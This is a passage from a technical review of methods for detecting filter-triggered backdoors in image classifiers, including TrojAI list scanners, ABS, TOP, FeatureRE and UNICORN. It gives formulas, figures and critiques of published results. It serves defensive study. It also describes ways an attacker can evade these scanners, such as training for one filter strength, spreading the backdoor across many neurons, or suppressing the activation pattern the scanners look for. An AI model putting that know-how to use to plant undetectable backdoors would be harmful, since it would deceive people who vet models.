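Here T_q is filter q, and t is any class other than s. The scanner divides c by the number of images in class s and raises an alarm if any of the resulting shares reaches a limit such as 80%. The highest share is 3/20 for the clean model in the table and 19/20 for the backdoored one. A ten-class model has 5 × 10 × 9 = 450 of these counts, but they all come from the same 1,000 outputs, so the correction needs no extra queries.

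A limit of 80% also allows for a few failures. If a backdoor produces a confident change on 95% of images, all 20 images will change only 36% of the time, but at least 16 will change 99.7% of the time. A percentage limit also scales with the number of images, unlike the fixed count in the 2022 version. A count of 16 is 80% of 20 images, but no single filter can reach it in a class with only 10.

The defender should leave out images that the model already misclassifies before filtering, because Reese and colleagues trace many false alarms to ordinary mistakes. If a filter moves images from many classes to the same target, the defender can also add up the counts for that target, since a universal trigger would have this effect.

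If the software worked as printed, the pooled counter may have caused some of the 17 false alarms among the holdout models. About half of the alarms came from the filter stage. Zhang and colleagues suspect another cause, natural backdoors in models that nobody tampered with. They note that these models respond almost exactly as backdoored ones do, which scattered changes across several filters would not fully explain. Recording the separate counts for each falsely flagged model would help tell the two causes apart.

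### What the defender has to know

Both papers reasonably call the scanner black-box. Although both algorithms take a model file with the network's structure and weights as their first input, they only run the model and read its outputs. They would therefore also work on a model behind an online service that returns confidence scores. The 0.999 limit needs those scores, so it would not work with a service that returns only the chosen class.

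More importantly, the method requires tuning on models already known to be clean or backdoored, which is how the researchers chose the limit of three sizes, the number of colours and the two output probabilities. A defender with one unfamiliar model can't repeat that tuning, and settings chosen for synthetic traffic signs may not suit faces or medical scans.

The scanner's largest advantage is that it tries exactly the five filters that the attackers in TrojAI chose from. The results therefore measure how well it recognises the effect of the right filter, not how well it would detect a backdoor triggered by a filter outside the list. One could estimate the latter by removing Kelvin from the list, for instance, and counting how many Kelvin models the other four filters still expose. Another filter with a sepia effect might activate the same backdoor, but the black-and-white Gotham probably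 would not.

Reese and colleagues analysed detectors from TrojAI's September 2022 image round and found them more than 20% less accurate on backdoored models without whole-image filter triggers. They suggest that filtering the whole image may be a poor way to avoid detection. But this finding is also limited, because the teams could train and tune their detectors on models from the same round, and a buyer usually has no such examples of the attacker's work.

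### Widening the list

The cheapest extension is to vary the strength of each filter. Blending the original image with the filtered one gives

x' = (1 − β)x + βT(x)

where β is 0 for the original and 1 for the full filter. At half strength, the sepia filter turns the orange-brown pixel (200, 120, 60) into (191, 141, 93), halfway to its full sepia value. An attacker can train the model to respond only near one strength, by including images with other strengths under their correct labels, so testing the full filter alone is not enough.

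Filters from other photo programs come next, including different versions of filters with the same name. Combinations are also possible, and their order matters. Kelvin followed by Gotham gives a black-and-white picture, but Gotham followed by Kelvin may have a sepia tint. The number of queries grows quickly, as these figures for 10 classes with 20 images each show:

| List | Transformations | Queries |
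|---|---|---|
| Five filters | 5 | 1,000 |
| Five filters at four strengths | 20 | 4,000 |
| 40 filters at four strengths | 160 | 32,000 |
| Ordered pairs of 40 filters at full strength | 1,560 | 312,000 |
| Ordered pairs of 40 filters, each at four strengths | 24,960 | 4,992,000 |

At 1,000 images per second, the third list takes about half a minute and the last about 83 minutes, plus the time to apply the filters. A defender who has the model file can run either, but one who pays an online service for each query may not be able to afford more than the third. To reduce the number of queries, the defender can first try each transformation on three images per class and continue only if at least two of the three move to the same class. This takes 15% of the queries in the full test, plus those needed to finish testing the transformations that pass. A backdoor that works on 95% of images passes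 99.3% of the time.

A defender can miss the right filter by applying it at the wrong stage or to the wrong part of the image. The example images in the TrojAI data measure 256 by 256 pixels, and the user crops them to 224 by 224 before classification. If a filter darkens the corners, cropping afterwards removes part of the dark area, so the defender should try filtering both before and after the crop. The September 2022 round included filters that covered only part of the image, and these were harder to detect than filters covering the whole image. To include them in the list, the defender has to repeat every transformation for each plausible region.

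False alarms also become more common as the list grows. Suppose each transformation has a 0.5% chance of pushing some pair of classes in a clean model over the limit. If these chances are independent, five transformations would flag about 2.5% of clean models, and 160 would flag about 55%. The actual increase would be smaller because different strengths of one filter have similar effects, but a limit that suits five transformations will usually be too low for 160.

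Comparing the suspect model with a trusted model for the same classes would help. If two signs differ only in colour, a black-and-white filter will confuse any model, including the trusted one. A change in prediction that occurs only in the suspect model deserves more attention. The defender should also look at the filtered pictures, because if a person can't tell two signs apart after filtering, a model's confusing them is not evidence of a backdoor.

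### Searching templates instead of a list

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a recent black-box method, partly follows this approach. It uses only the model's outputs to search for triggers that fit general templates for patches, blended patterns, warps and filters. For each target class, it uses simulated annealing, which starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change to it. The search keeps changes that improve the trigger and, early on, some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

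An ordinary attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because a slightly better trigger may not change the class of any image. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version:

score = average over the images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ controls how sharply the score rises when the target overtakes the others. The scanner normally reports a backdoor if the score exceeds 95%. (They recommend a λ of 0.6, but with probabilities the formula can't then exceed 0.65. Anyone who implements it as printed needs a λ of at least 2.95 for the 95% limit to be reachable.)

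In tests with universal filter triggers on four image datasets, the method detected between 96% and 100% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean ones. With class-specific filters, it detected every backdoored model on three of the datasets, but only 74% on German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse detected 4% of those traffic-sign models, according to figures that Popovic and colleagues mostly took from Fu and colleagues' experiments.

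These results cover only the two filters that Fu and colleagues used, the vintage style and the colour negative. Popovic and colleagues give the search spaces for patches, blending, warping and learned noise, but not for filters. So it is unclear how many photo filters the template can represent, or whether it would find a filter very different from the vintage style.

The search also takes far more computation than testing a short list of filters. With 32 images and 10,000 steps, it evaluates about 320,000 images per target class, or 3.2 million for a ten-class model. For patches, this took around a minute per class on one graphics processor.

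*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) also presents a black-box defence against varied triggers, but for a model already in use. The defence examines suspicious regions of each incoming image and tries to remove the trigger, so it doesn't provide a longer list of filters for testing a model in advance. There still seems to be no public test of such a list with different strengths, combinations and filters unknown to the defender.

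Popovic and colleagues compare their scanner to antivirus software, which works from a database of known threats. The scanner can catch a new attack that behaves like an existing template, but it may miss a different kind of attack until someone adds a template for it.

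## Recovering an unknown filter as a simple function

A list of known filters doesn't help if the attacker wrote a new one. The defender can still try trigger inversion, replacing the mask and pattern that patch scanners use with a formula for filters. The formula has to be flexible enough to imitate the attacker's filter but not so flexible that it can make any model give any answer.

### Twelve numbers instead of 200,704

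On images of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch search such as Neural Cleanse fits one mask value and three colour values for each of the 50,176 pixels. That makes 4 × 50,176 = 200,704 numbers. A simple colour filter needs far fewer. If x stands for the red, green and blue values of one pixel, the filter is

x' = Ax + b

Here A is a 3-by-3 matrix and b is a list of three constants. Each new colour value is a weighted sum of the three old ones plus a constant, and the same 12 numbers apply to every pixel of every image.

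The sepia filter has exactly this form apart from the cap at 255, with its nine coefficients in A and zeros in b. A black-and-white filter has three equal rows in A. A colour negative has −1 along the diagonal of A, zeros elsewhere in A, and 255 in every entry of b. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on reconstructing triggers from images used in an attack, the Nashville filter also applies a linear change to each colour value, and the change is the same at every pixel. It would therefore need only six of the 12 numbers.

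The search doesn't have to recover the attacker's exact filter. Any A and b that activate the backdoor are enough to expose it.

### Fitting the filter by gradient descent

For each possible target class t, the search solves

minimise over A and b: average over the clean images of [ L(f(x'), t) + λ(1 − SSIM(x, x')) ]

In this formula, x is an image and x' is the same image after the filter has changed every pixel. The loss L is small when the model assigns the filtered image to class t. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small regions of two images by brightness, contrast and structure. It is 1 for identical images and can fall to −1. The weight λ controls how strongly the search avoids distortion.

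Without this penalty, the search would succeed on clean models too, as a patch search would with no size limit. It could set A to zero and b to a single colour, which turns every picture into the same plain rectangle, and the model has to assign that rectangle to some class. The penalty is high for this solution because a plain rectangle has none of the original structure.

The search starts with a filter that changes nothing, with ones along the diagonal of A and zeros everywhere else. At each step it computes how the objective would change if each colour value in the filtered images rose slightly. This gives three numbers per pixel, written g. The chain rule converts them into gradients for the filter:

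gradient for A = Σ g xᵀ

gradient for b = Σ g

The sums run over all pixels of all images, and the entry of g xᵀ in row i and column j is gᵢ times xⱼ. The search subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from the corresponding parameter, A or b, then repeats.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and a pixel with value (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) has g = (−0.1, 0, 0.2), so the objective falls if the red value rises or the blue value drops. If this were the only pixel and the multiple were 0.1, the red row of A would change from (1, 0, 0) to (1.008, 0.005, 0.002), and the red entry of b from 0 to 0.01. The new filter would raise the pixel's red value to 0.819 and lower its blue value to 0.161.

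With 20 images, about a million pixels contribute to each of the filter's 12 numbers. In a patch search, each pattern value depends on only 20 pixels, one from each image, so a few unusual images have more influence. But a step of the filter search is hardly faster than a step of the patch search, because both spend most of their time running the network forwards and backwards.

The penalty can also rule out a genuine trigger, such as the colour negative used by Fu and colleagues. A colour negative swaps light and dark areas, so its SSIM with the original is negative, even though a person can still recognise the picture. A search with a large λ would therefore avoid this filter.

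### How ABS finds suspicious neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) uses a related formula but first examines the network's neurons to narrow the search. Liu and colleagues assume that poisoned training makes at least one inner neuron respond strongly to the trigger, and that this neuron raises the target class's score whatever else the image shows. An ordinary class usually depends on several features together, so changing one neuron shouldn't have this effect on every image.

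ABS runs the model on a clean image and records the activation of every neuron. It then picks one neuron, keeps the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and tries a range of values for the chosen one. For each value, it runs the remaining layers and records the output for every class. In the paper's example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal picture. Raising it to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the model's answer.

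In networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero, each output follows a series of straight lines as the chosen activation changes. ABS could compute these lines exactly, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact version took hours on a complex model. The practical version instead samples points, adding more wherever three neighbouring points don't lie roughly on a line. It stops when every output reaches a constant slope.

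ABS then gives each neuron n a score:

rise(n, t) = the smallest increase, over all images not in class t, from the original output for t to its highest output while n varies

score(n) = largest rise − second-largest rise

Using the smallest increase removes neurons that affect only some images. Subtracting the second-largest increase removes neurons that respond to a feature two classes share. For example, if a neuron raises "car" by 9, 8 and 10 on three images and every other class by at most 1, its score is at least 8 − 1 = 7. A neuron that raises "car" by 8 and "truck" by 7 scores only 1.

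ABS keeps the ten neurons with the highest scores. One image per class is enough for this stage, because a universal backdoor should respond the same way to any starting image.

### How ABS reconstructs the filter

A high score doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since it may be impossible for any real image to give the neuron the required activation. ABS therefore searches for a change to the image that does. For patches it uses a mask and a pattern. For filters it uses

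x' = stack([x, maxpool(x), minpool(x), avgpool(x)]) · trigger

The three pooled images contain the maximum, minimum and average pixel values in a small window around each position. The formula stacks them with the original image, and "trigger" contains the weights that combine all four into a new image. Liu and colleagues include the pooled images because many image transformations rely on such statistics.

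The paper doesn't give the size of "trigger". A follow-up, *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), calls it a "one-layer kernel", which suggests the same weights at every position. If those weights can also mix colours, each pixel has 4 × 3 = 12 inputs and three outputs, so the filter has 36 weights. Setting the weights of the pooled images to zero leaves Ax. The printed formula has no constant b, so a black region with a value of 0 stays black. The formula therefore can't reproduce a colour negative, or a filter that fades black to grey, unless the software rescales the colours first.

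ABS then minimises

cost = w₁f₂ − w₂f₁ + w₃|m| − w₄ SSIM(x, x')

f₁ is the activation of the suspicious neuron, and f₂ is the change in the other neurons of its layer. The search is meant to increase f₁ while keeping f₂ small. The printed algorithm sums the signed changes in f₂, which would reward lowering the other activations. Measuring the amount of change, as the text describes, requires absolute values. The mask size |m| matters only for patches, so the SSIM term is the only limit on how much a filter distorts the image.

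The weight of that term, w₄, makes a large difference. On one network architecture, the reconstructed filters worked on 98% of images when w₄ was between 0.1 and 10, but on 25% when it was 100 and 10% when it was 1,000.

### The missing threshold

ABS fits each trigger on 30% of the supplied images and tests it on the rest. It measures the share of images that the reconstructed trigger moves to the target class, which Liu and colleagues call the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR).

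ABS also reconstructs triggers for 100 randomly chosen neurons and flags the model if a suspicious neuron's REASR is an outlier among theirs. It has no fixed REASR threshold, and the paper doesn't say how far from the others a value must be to count as an outlier. The paper reports the raw rates instead of verdicts because the verdicts depend on the settings. The public code from Liu, the first author, saves pictures of triggers with a REASR above 80%, but nothing indicates that 80% is the threshold for a verdict.

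### Results for patches and filters

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones. They trained 170 of the backdoored models and took the other seven from earlier work. The design implies that 44 of the backdoored models had a filter trigger, either Nashville or Gotham, and the other 133 had patches, watermarks or faint pixel patterns.

The table gives the REASR for the models they trained. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

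| Dataset and network | Highest clean model | Patches and pixel patterns | Nashville | Gotham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 80% | 90–100% | 90% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80% | 90–100% | 100% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 60% | 90–100% | 90% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 60% | 90–100% | 90% | 100% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 33% | 97–100% | 98% | 100% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 65% | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |
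| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 53% | 93–100% | 100% | 98% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 20% (one model) | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The reconstructed filters worked about as well as the reconstructed patches and better than any trigger found in a clean model, but the margin is narrow for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. ABS had only ten images for each CIFAR-10 model, so the difference between 80% and 90% is about one image.

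A separate comparison lists the "detection accuracy" of ABS on filters as 90% to 100%, against 17% to 33% for Neural Cleanse with the full training set. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of models it detected, but Liu and colleagues describe the ABS figures as averages of the REASR. The comparison therefore shows that the patch search usually failed on filters, but not how many filter models ABS would have flagged.

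The choice of filters in the test also favoured ABS. The paper covers only filters that a single layer of transformation can describe, and it counts both Nashville and Gotham among them. A filter outside that group could have a much lower REASR.

### The version entered in TrojAI

According to Liu, the competition version's loss function includes a term that raises the model's output for the target class, so the search no longer relies on the suspicious neuron alone.

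The entry also included EX-RAY, a step that discards triggers resembling natural differences between two classes. The PurduePAML repository *Exray* lists separate functions in the third-round code that apply this step to patch triggers and filter triggers.

Liu, Shen and colleagues report that ABS alone had a leaderboard ROC-AUC of 0.736 in the second round, 0.822 in the third and 0.549 in the fourth. Adding EX-RAY raised the scores to 0.892, 0.900 and 0.902. All these scores combine polygon and filter triggers. Zhang and colleagues give ABS a score of 0.910 in the third round, which is much closer to 0.900 than to 0.822, so they probably compared their list-based scanner with ABS and EX-RAY together.

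### Trying one image's filter on the others

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, use a different simple formula:

x' = x + w ∗ x, with ‖w‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ∗ means convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and w contains the weights. A limit on the size of w replaces the SSIM penalty.

For each image, the search looks for the change that moves the model furthest from its original answer, then tries that change on the other images. It doesn't start with a target class or a suspicious neuron. The main measure is the share of all these trials that move an image to the most common destination class. In a clean model, a change that works on one image is less likely to move the others to the same class.

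The complete detector combines filter searches with searches for small sets of pixels, at several strengths. Huster and Ekwedike calibrated it on a quarter of the TrojAI training models. Its ROC-AUC in the second round was 0.86 for filter triggers and 0.89 for polygons. In the third round it was 0.79 for filters and 0.90 for polygons.

They also trained ten CIFAR-10 models, five of them with a Gotham backdoor. The filter searches alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the full set. But each trial used eight models for calibration and only two for testing, so this difference is weak evidence.

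In both TrojAI rounds, the filter searches alone also scored above 0.7 on polygon backdoors. A successful filter search therefore suggests a backdoor, but doesn't prove that the attacker used a filter.

### Filters the formula cannot express

A search that uses the same A and b at every pixel can't reproduce a vignette, the darkening of an image towards its corners. A vignette may leave a white pixel at the centre unchanged and turn one in the corner grey, but Ax + b gives both the same colour. The pooled images in ABS don't solve this if it uses the same weights everywhere, because a white area has the same local maximum, minimum and average in the corner as at the centre.

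The defender can extend the formula to cover vignettes and borders. Multiplying the result by 1 − kr², where r is the distance from the centre, adds a simple vignette with only one more parameter, k. A plain border needs four more parameters, for its width and colour.

Some filters change colours nonlinearly. To model them, the formula can include the squares and pairwise products of the three colour values, which adds 18 coefficients for a total of 30. Blur depends on neighbouring pixels. Average pooling and convolution can reproduce some kinds of blur, but only within their windows.

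*BEAGLE* uses a much more flexible function, with a separate 3-by-3 grid of weights and a constant for every colour value at every position. This can express vignettes and slight blur, but it needs about 1.5 million numbers for a 224-by-224 image. The method fits them using images that already contain the attacker's trigger, which a defender vetting a new model doesn't have.

An incomplete formula can still find the backdoor if the model responds mainly to the filter's colour cast. It is likely to fail if the attacker has trained the model to ignore the colour cast unless the vignette is also present. Adding terms reduces this risk but gives the search more ways to fit a clean model. Wang and colleagues replace the fixed formula with a learned network and use the inspected model's activations to restrict that network.

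### Backdoors spread over many neurons

ABS can miss a backdoor that needs several neurons to act together. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this problem in their ordinary models. On 15 models with patch triggers, exciting all the suspicious neurons together gave no better reconstructions than exciting one.

They then trained models to evade ABS. One method evened out the activations within a layer, and two others limited the difference between activations on clean and triggered images. ABS still detected all of these models, but it had to reconstruct triggers for 40 neurons instead of 10. The researchers stopped strengthening the evasion once it reduced clean accuracy by more than 3%, so an attacker willing to lose more accuracy might succeed. They don't say whether any of these models had a filter trigger.

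ABS could stimulate neurons in groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs.

Class-specific backdoors pose a different problem for ABS, which is designed to find triggers that work on images from every class. In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues put ten class-specific backdoors in a CIFAR-10 network. With five extra images per class, ABS reconstructed working triggers for nine of them. But it also found a trigger with a REASR of 100% for the deer class in clean models.

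### Cost on large networks

ABS took 115 seconds to scan the smallest CIFAR-10 network, about 21 minutes for ResNet110, and 82 minutes for the ImageNet network. A face-recognition network with 2,622 classes took just over five hours, and stimulating neurons took all but five minutes of that time. Neural Cleanse hadn't finished scanning the same network after 96 hours.

Scanning takes even longer for models that locate several objects in one picture. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while the TrojAI time limit was 10 minutes.

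Fitting A and b directly avoids the stimulation stage but requires a search for every possible target. For class-specific backdoors, it requires a search for every ordered pair of classes, or 600 searches for a model with 25 classes.

### Good fits in clean models

The most serious problem is that a simple filter can often change a clean model's answers too. Liu, Shen and colleagues counted the models that ABS flagged before EX-RAY removed any triggers:

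| TrojAI round | Type of trigger | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Polygon | 254 of 276 (92%) | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| Second | Filter | 260 of 276 (94%) | 293 of 552 (53%) |
| Third | Polygon | 235 of 252 (93%) | 208 of 504 (41%) |
| Third | Filter | 213 of 252 (85%) | 334 of 504 (66%) |
| Fourth | Polygon | 137 of 143 (96%) | 355 of 504 (70%) |
| Fourth | Filter | 331 of 361 (92%) | 376 of 504 (75%) |

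The search settings were deliberately permissive, to give EX-RAY many false alarms to remove. Stricter settings would flag fewer clean models, but the filter search produced more false alarms than the patch search in every round. If a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a filter backdoor, an alarm from the filter search would raise that chance only to 56%, given the error rates from the third round.

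Having fewer images also makes it easier to find a filter that moves them all to another class. The fourth round provided two to five images per class, compared with 10 to 20 in the earlier rounds.

More images won't remove every false alarm, because some filters change a feature that really does distinguish two classes. If two traffic signs have the same shape and symbol but one is red and the other blue, a matrix A that swaps the red and blue channels turns one sign into the other. A clean model should change its prediction for every such image. Patch searches have a similar problem. For CIFAR-10, ABS found patches resembling antlers that made clean models classify most images as deer.

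In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) also tested ABS, Neural Cleanse and K-Arm on backdoors with large or varying triggers, including filters. The three scanners were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

Comparing a model with others trained for the same task can help interpret a good fit. Liu and colleagues ran the patch search on 30 downloaded models whose history they didn't know, 15 for estimating age and 15 for gender. The highest REASR among the gender models was 86%, but two others had 83% and 80%. One age model had 88%, and the next highest had 57%. They judged that age model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but couldn't tell from the scan whether anyone had tampered with it.

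## Recovering an arbitrary transformation through the model's activations

A neural network that turns one image into another can learn vignettes, blurs and nonlinear colour changes without the defender adding a term for each. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang and colleagues introduced FeatureRE, which trains such a network to imitate the trigger. But the network can also learn changes that make a clean model misclassify images.

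### Why an unrestricted network always finds something

A network F that can change an image x in any way could return a picture of the target class every time, just as a patch search with no size limit could.

Requiring F(x) to resemble x rules out that solution but not adversarial noise, which changes a classifier's answer through patterns too faint for a person to notice. A network with millions of weights can learn to compute a different pattern for each image. Clean classifiers are also vulnerable to such noise, so a limit on visible change can't separate them from backdoored ones.

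FeatureRE therefore adds a condition on the model's activations. A universal trigger should produce about the same values in some of them whatever the image shows, while noise tailored to each image need not.

### The hyperplane observation

Suppose an inner layer has only two activations. The first, a₁, responds to the shape of the sign, and the second, a₂, responds to a brown colour cast. In a backdoored model, the sepia filter raises a₂ to about 8, and the later layers report a speed limit sign whenever a₂ is near 8, whatever the value of a₁. A clean model instead reports a speed limit sign whenever a₂ is larger than a₁, and tailored noise raises a₂ just enough in each image. These are invented values of (a₁, a₂) for four images:

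| Image | Before any change | Backdoored model, after the filter | Clean model, after tailored noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 8.0) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 1.0) | (4.3, 8.2) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (7, 0.2) | (6.6, 7.9) | (7, 8) |
| 4 | (9, 1.1) | (8.8, 8.1) | (9, 10) |

In a plot of a₂ against a₁, the filtered images lie almost on a horizontal line, while the noisy ones lie on a slope. The standard deviation of a₂ is 0.11 for the filtered images and 3.0 for the noisy ones. Overwriting a₂ with 8.05 in the clean activations of image 2 also makes the backdoored model output the target class without the filter.

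Wang and colleagues call the horizontal line a hyperplane. In a larger layer, a mask m selects the activations that matter, v holds the values they share, and the hyperplane contains every set of activations a for which m ⊙ a = m ⊙ v. They use the term loosely, because a strict hyperplane fixes only one condition. The last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a common network, has 8,192 activations for CIFAR-10 images, so a mask over 5% of them fixes about 410 values and leaves the rest free.

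Equal values alone don't prove that there is a backdoor. In the example, noise that raised a₂ to 10 in every image would also make the clean model misclassify them, and the standard deviation would be zero. In a real network, little more than averaging and a linear step may follow the last convolutional layer, so large enough values in a few activations can make the network predict any class. The test therefore depends on whether a modest change to the image can produce those values.

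### How FeatureRE searches

FeatureRE splits the model in two, normally at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, computes activations from an image, and the second part, B, computes the class from the activations. For a target class t, the search solves

minimise over F and m: L(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ v), t)

where v = the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images

subject to ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁, std(m ⊙ A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂ and ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃

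The loss L is small when the model predicts class t from the clean activations with the masked ones overwritten. The limit τ₁ restricts how much F changes the image (0.15 by default), τ₂ restricts how much the masked activations vary between images (0.25 by default), and τ₃ restricts the size of the mask (5% of the layer by default). F is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into a coarse summary and then rebuilds it at full size.

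Each round of the search improves F with m fixed, then m with F fixed. A penalty applies only when a value exceeds its limit. After up to 400 rounds, FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the overwritten activations make the model classify more than 80% of the images as t.

This 80% applies to activations that the search combines from two sources, not to the filtered images themselves, so the scanner can flag a model even if F(x) never changes the model's answer. A defender who wants to see a working filter should also run F(x) through the whole model.

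The limit on image change is fairly tight for a photo filter. Wang and colleagues measure the mean squared change after standardising the colours, and on CIFAR-10 their limit of 0.15 allows a typical change of about 20 of the 255 levels. Full sepia would change an image made of equal parts of the four example pixels from the first section by about 26 levels. The search would therefore have to use either about three-quarters of the filter's strength or another change that has the same effect on the model. A colour negative would far exceed the limit.

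On backdoors with a different trigger for every image, raising the limit τ₁ from 0.15 to 0.35 increased the number of backdoored models found from 19 to 20 out of 20, but also raised the number of false alarms from one to three out of 20.

### What supports the observation

Nobody has proved that every backdoor creates such a hyperplane. Wang and colleagues argue that if a trigger works on any image, the activations that represent the image's content can't matter once the trigger is present. For a class-specific trigger, this argument holds only for images of the source class, because the content of other images still matters.

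Their direct evidence is a set of plots from ResNet18 models with six kinds of backdoor, including a filter. They picked the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor and plotted the combined size of their activations. Triggered images had similar values, unlike clean images. However, a similar combined size doesn't show that the individual activations agree, since different pairs such as (3, 4) and (5, 0) can both have length 5.

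*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) later tested the idea more directly by keeping the trigger-related activations of a backdoored model and replacing the others with those of 100 random clean images. The model still chose the target class 95.32% of the time. The paper presents the underlying claim as a corollary, but the claim rests on this kind of measurement, and the model in the experiment had a patch backdoor. An attacker can also train a model specifically to avoid this pattern, which reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%.

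### FeatureRE's results on filters

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE against seven attacks, using handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks used a patch, a photo filter, a warp, a trigger generated separately for each image, invisible noise that encodes text, a wave pattern, and poisoned images that keep their correct labels. For the filter attack, they applied the Nashville filter to 5% of the training images.

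Given ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 CIFAR-10 models with the filter backdoor and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models, for an accuracy of 93%. With only 20 backdoored models, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. In a smaller test on images of 224 by 224 pixels, it detected four of five models with the filter backdoor and flagged none of the five clean ones.

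On the same CIFAR-10 task, ABS found 13 of the 20 filter models without a false alarm. The gap between the two methods was wider for warps, where FeatureRE found 18 and ABS found 11, and widest for triggers that differ from image to image, where FeatureRE found 19 and ABS found 3. This fits the methods' designs, since ABS already has a formula for filters such as Nashville, and a learned network therefore helps less with them than with triggers that no simple formula covers.

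The overall detection accuracy is also 93%, but it averages six tests, three of which used warps, so it adds little to the CIFAR-10 result as evidence about filters.

FeatureRE can also repair a model by reversing the sign of every activation in the mask. On the filter models, this cut the attack success rate from 98.98% to 0.29%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.30% to 91.26%. Across five tests, the average attack success rate fell from 96.76% to 0.26%.

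Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from the same repair in *BAN*. Across five CIFAR-10 backdoors, the average attack success rate after repair was 47.45%. The repair removed a warp trigger and one that varied between images, but a patch trigger still worked 99.79% of the time, and a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels worked 98.13% of the time. They used the default settings, which had failed to detect even patches in their own models, so better settings might have helped.

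### UNICORN: a patch in another space

UNICORN extends the patch formula. In place of overwriting part of the image, the trigger overwrites part of some other description of the image:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

The function φ converts the image into the other description, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, the formula is the ordinary patch formula with mask m and pattern p.

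The sepia filter shows how a filter can become a kind of patch. In every filtered pixel that stays below the cap of 255, green is about 0.89 times red and blue about 0.69 times red. If φ describes each pixel by its brightness and these two ratios, sepia overwrites the ratios with these constants and keeps the brightness, though it lightens the picture somewhat.

Any filter fits this formula, because the definition only requires φ⁻¹ to undo φ on ordinary images. For example, φ could copy the image and append a 0, the trigger could change the 0 to a 1, and φ⁻¹ could apply the attacker's filter whenever it receives a 1. The search therefore needs constraints beyond the formula itself.

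Wang and colleagues learn φ and φ⁻¹ as two U-Nets, P and Q, and minimise the loss L(f(x'), t) for the complete model f under these conditions:

| Condition | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Q(P(x)) must reproduce x | Difference below 0.01 |
| The mask m must be small | 10% of the learned space |
| x' must resemble x | SSIM above 0.85 |
| A few activations of x' must be enough to produce class t | Loss below 0.5 |

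UNICORN can't simply use the colour ratios from the sepia example, because they make up two-thirds of that description, which is more than the mask limit allows. P has to learn a space in which the filter's effect fits into a tenth of the space.

The last condition is the counterpart of FeatureRE's hyperplane. UNICORN combines a small set of activations from the transformed image with the remaining ones from a different clean image, then checks whether the later layers still output class t. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for that class. Unlike FeatureRE, UNICORN only requires the selected activations to override the rest, not to be nearly equal across images.

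On one CIFAR-10 network, removing this condition lowered the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%, and the rate for the Kelvin filter from 95.54% to 55.42%. This is surprising, because a search with fewer restrictions should find it easier to fool the model. But Wang and colleagues measured success on new images. Without the condition, the networks probably learned changes that worked on the images used for fitting but didn't carry over to others.

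The condition isn't enough by itself either. Adding it to Neural Cleanse, which keeps the ordinary patch formula, raised detection accuracy on models with the 1977 filter from 52.5% to only 55.0%.

### Why 95.60% is not a detection rate

UNICORN's recovered triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average in tests covering eight attacks, nine network architectures and ten clean images per class. For the three attacks that used Instagram filters (1977, Kelvin and Moon), the average was 96.55%.

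This number is the share of new images that a recovered trigger sends to the target class, in models that Wang and colleagues had backdoored themselves. It excludes clean models, so it doesn't measure how often the method raises a false alarm. A method that found equally effective triggers in every clean model would get the same score, but it couldn't distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

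A separate detection test flags a model if the recovered trigger for any class works on more than 90% of images. UNICORN flagged all 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with the 1977 filter and one of 20 clean models, for an accuracy of 97.5%. Neural Cleanse detected two of the 20 backdoored models.

UNICORN did this without recovering the filter exactly. On another network, the activations produced by the recovered and original 1977 filters had a cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

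Xu, Liu and colleagues had trouble reproducing the low false-alarm rate. With its default settings, UNICORN recovered triggers that could fool any of their models, so it flagged all the clean ones. FeatureRE, by contrast, missed even simple patches because its limits were too strict. The researchers had to adjust both methods before comparing them, so the verdict depends heavily on a few limits that a defender must set in advance.

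### BTI-DBF: starting from the clean features

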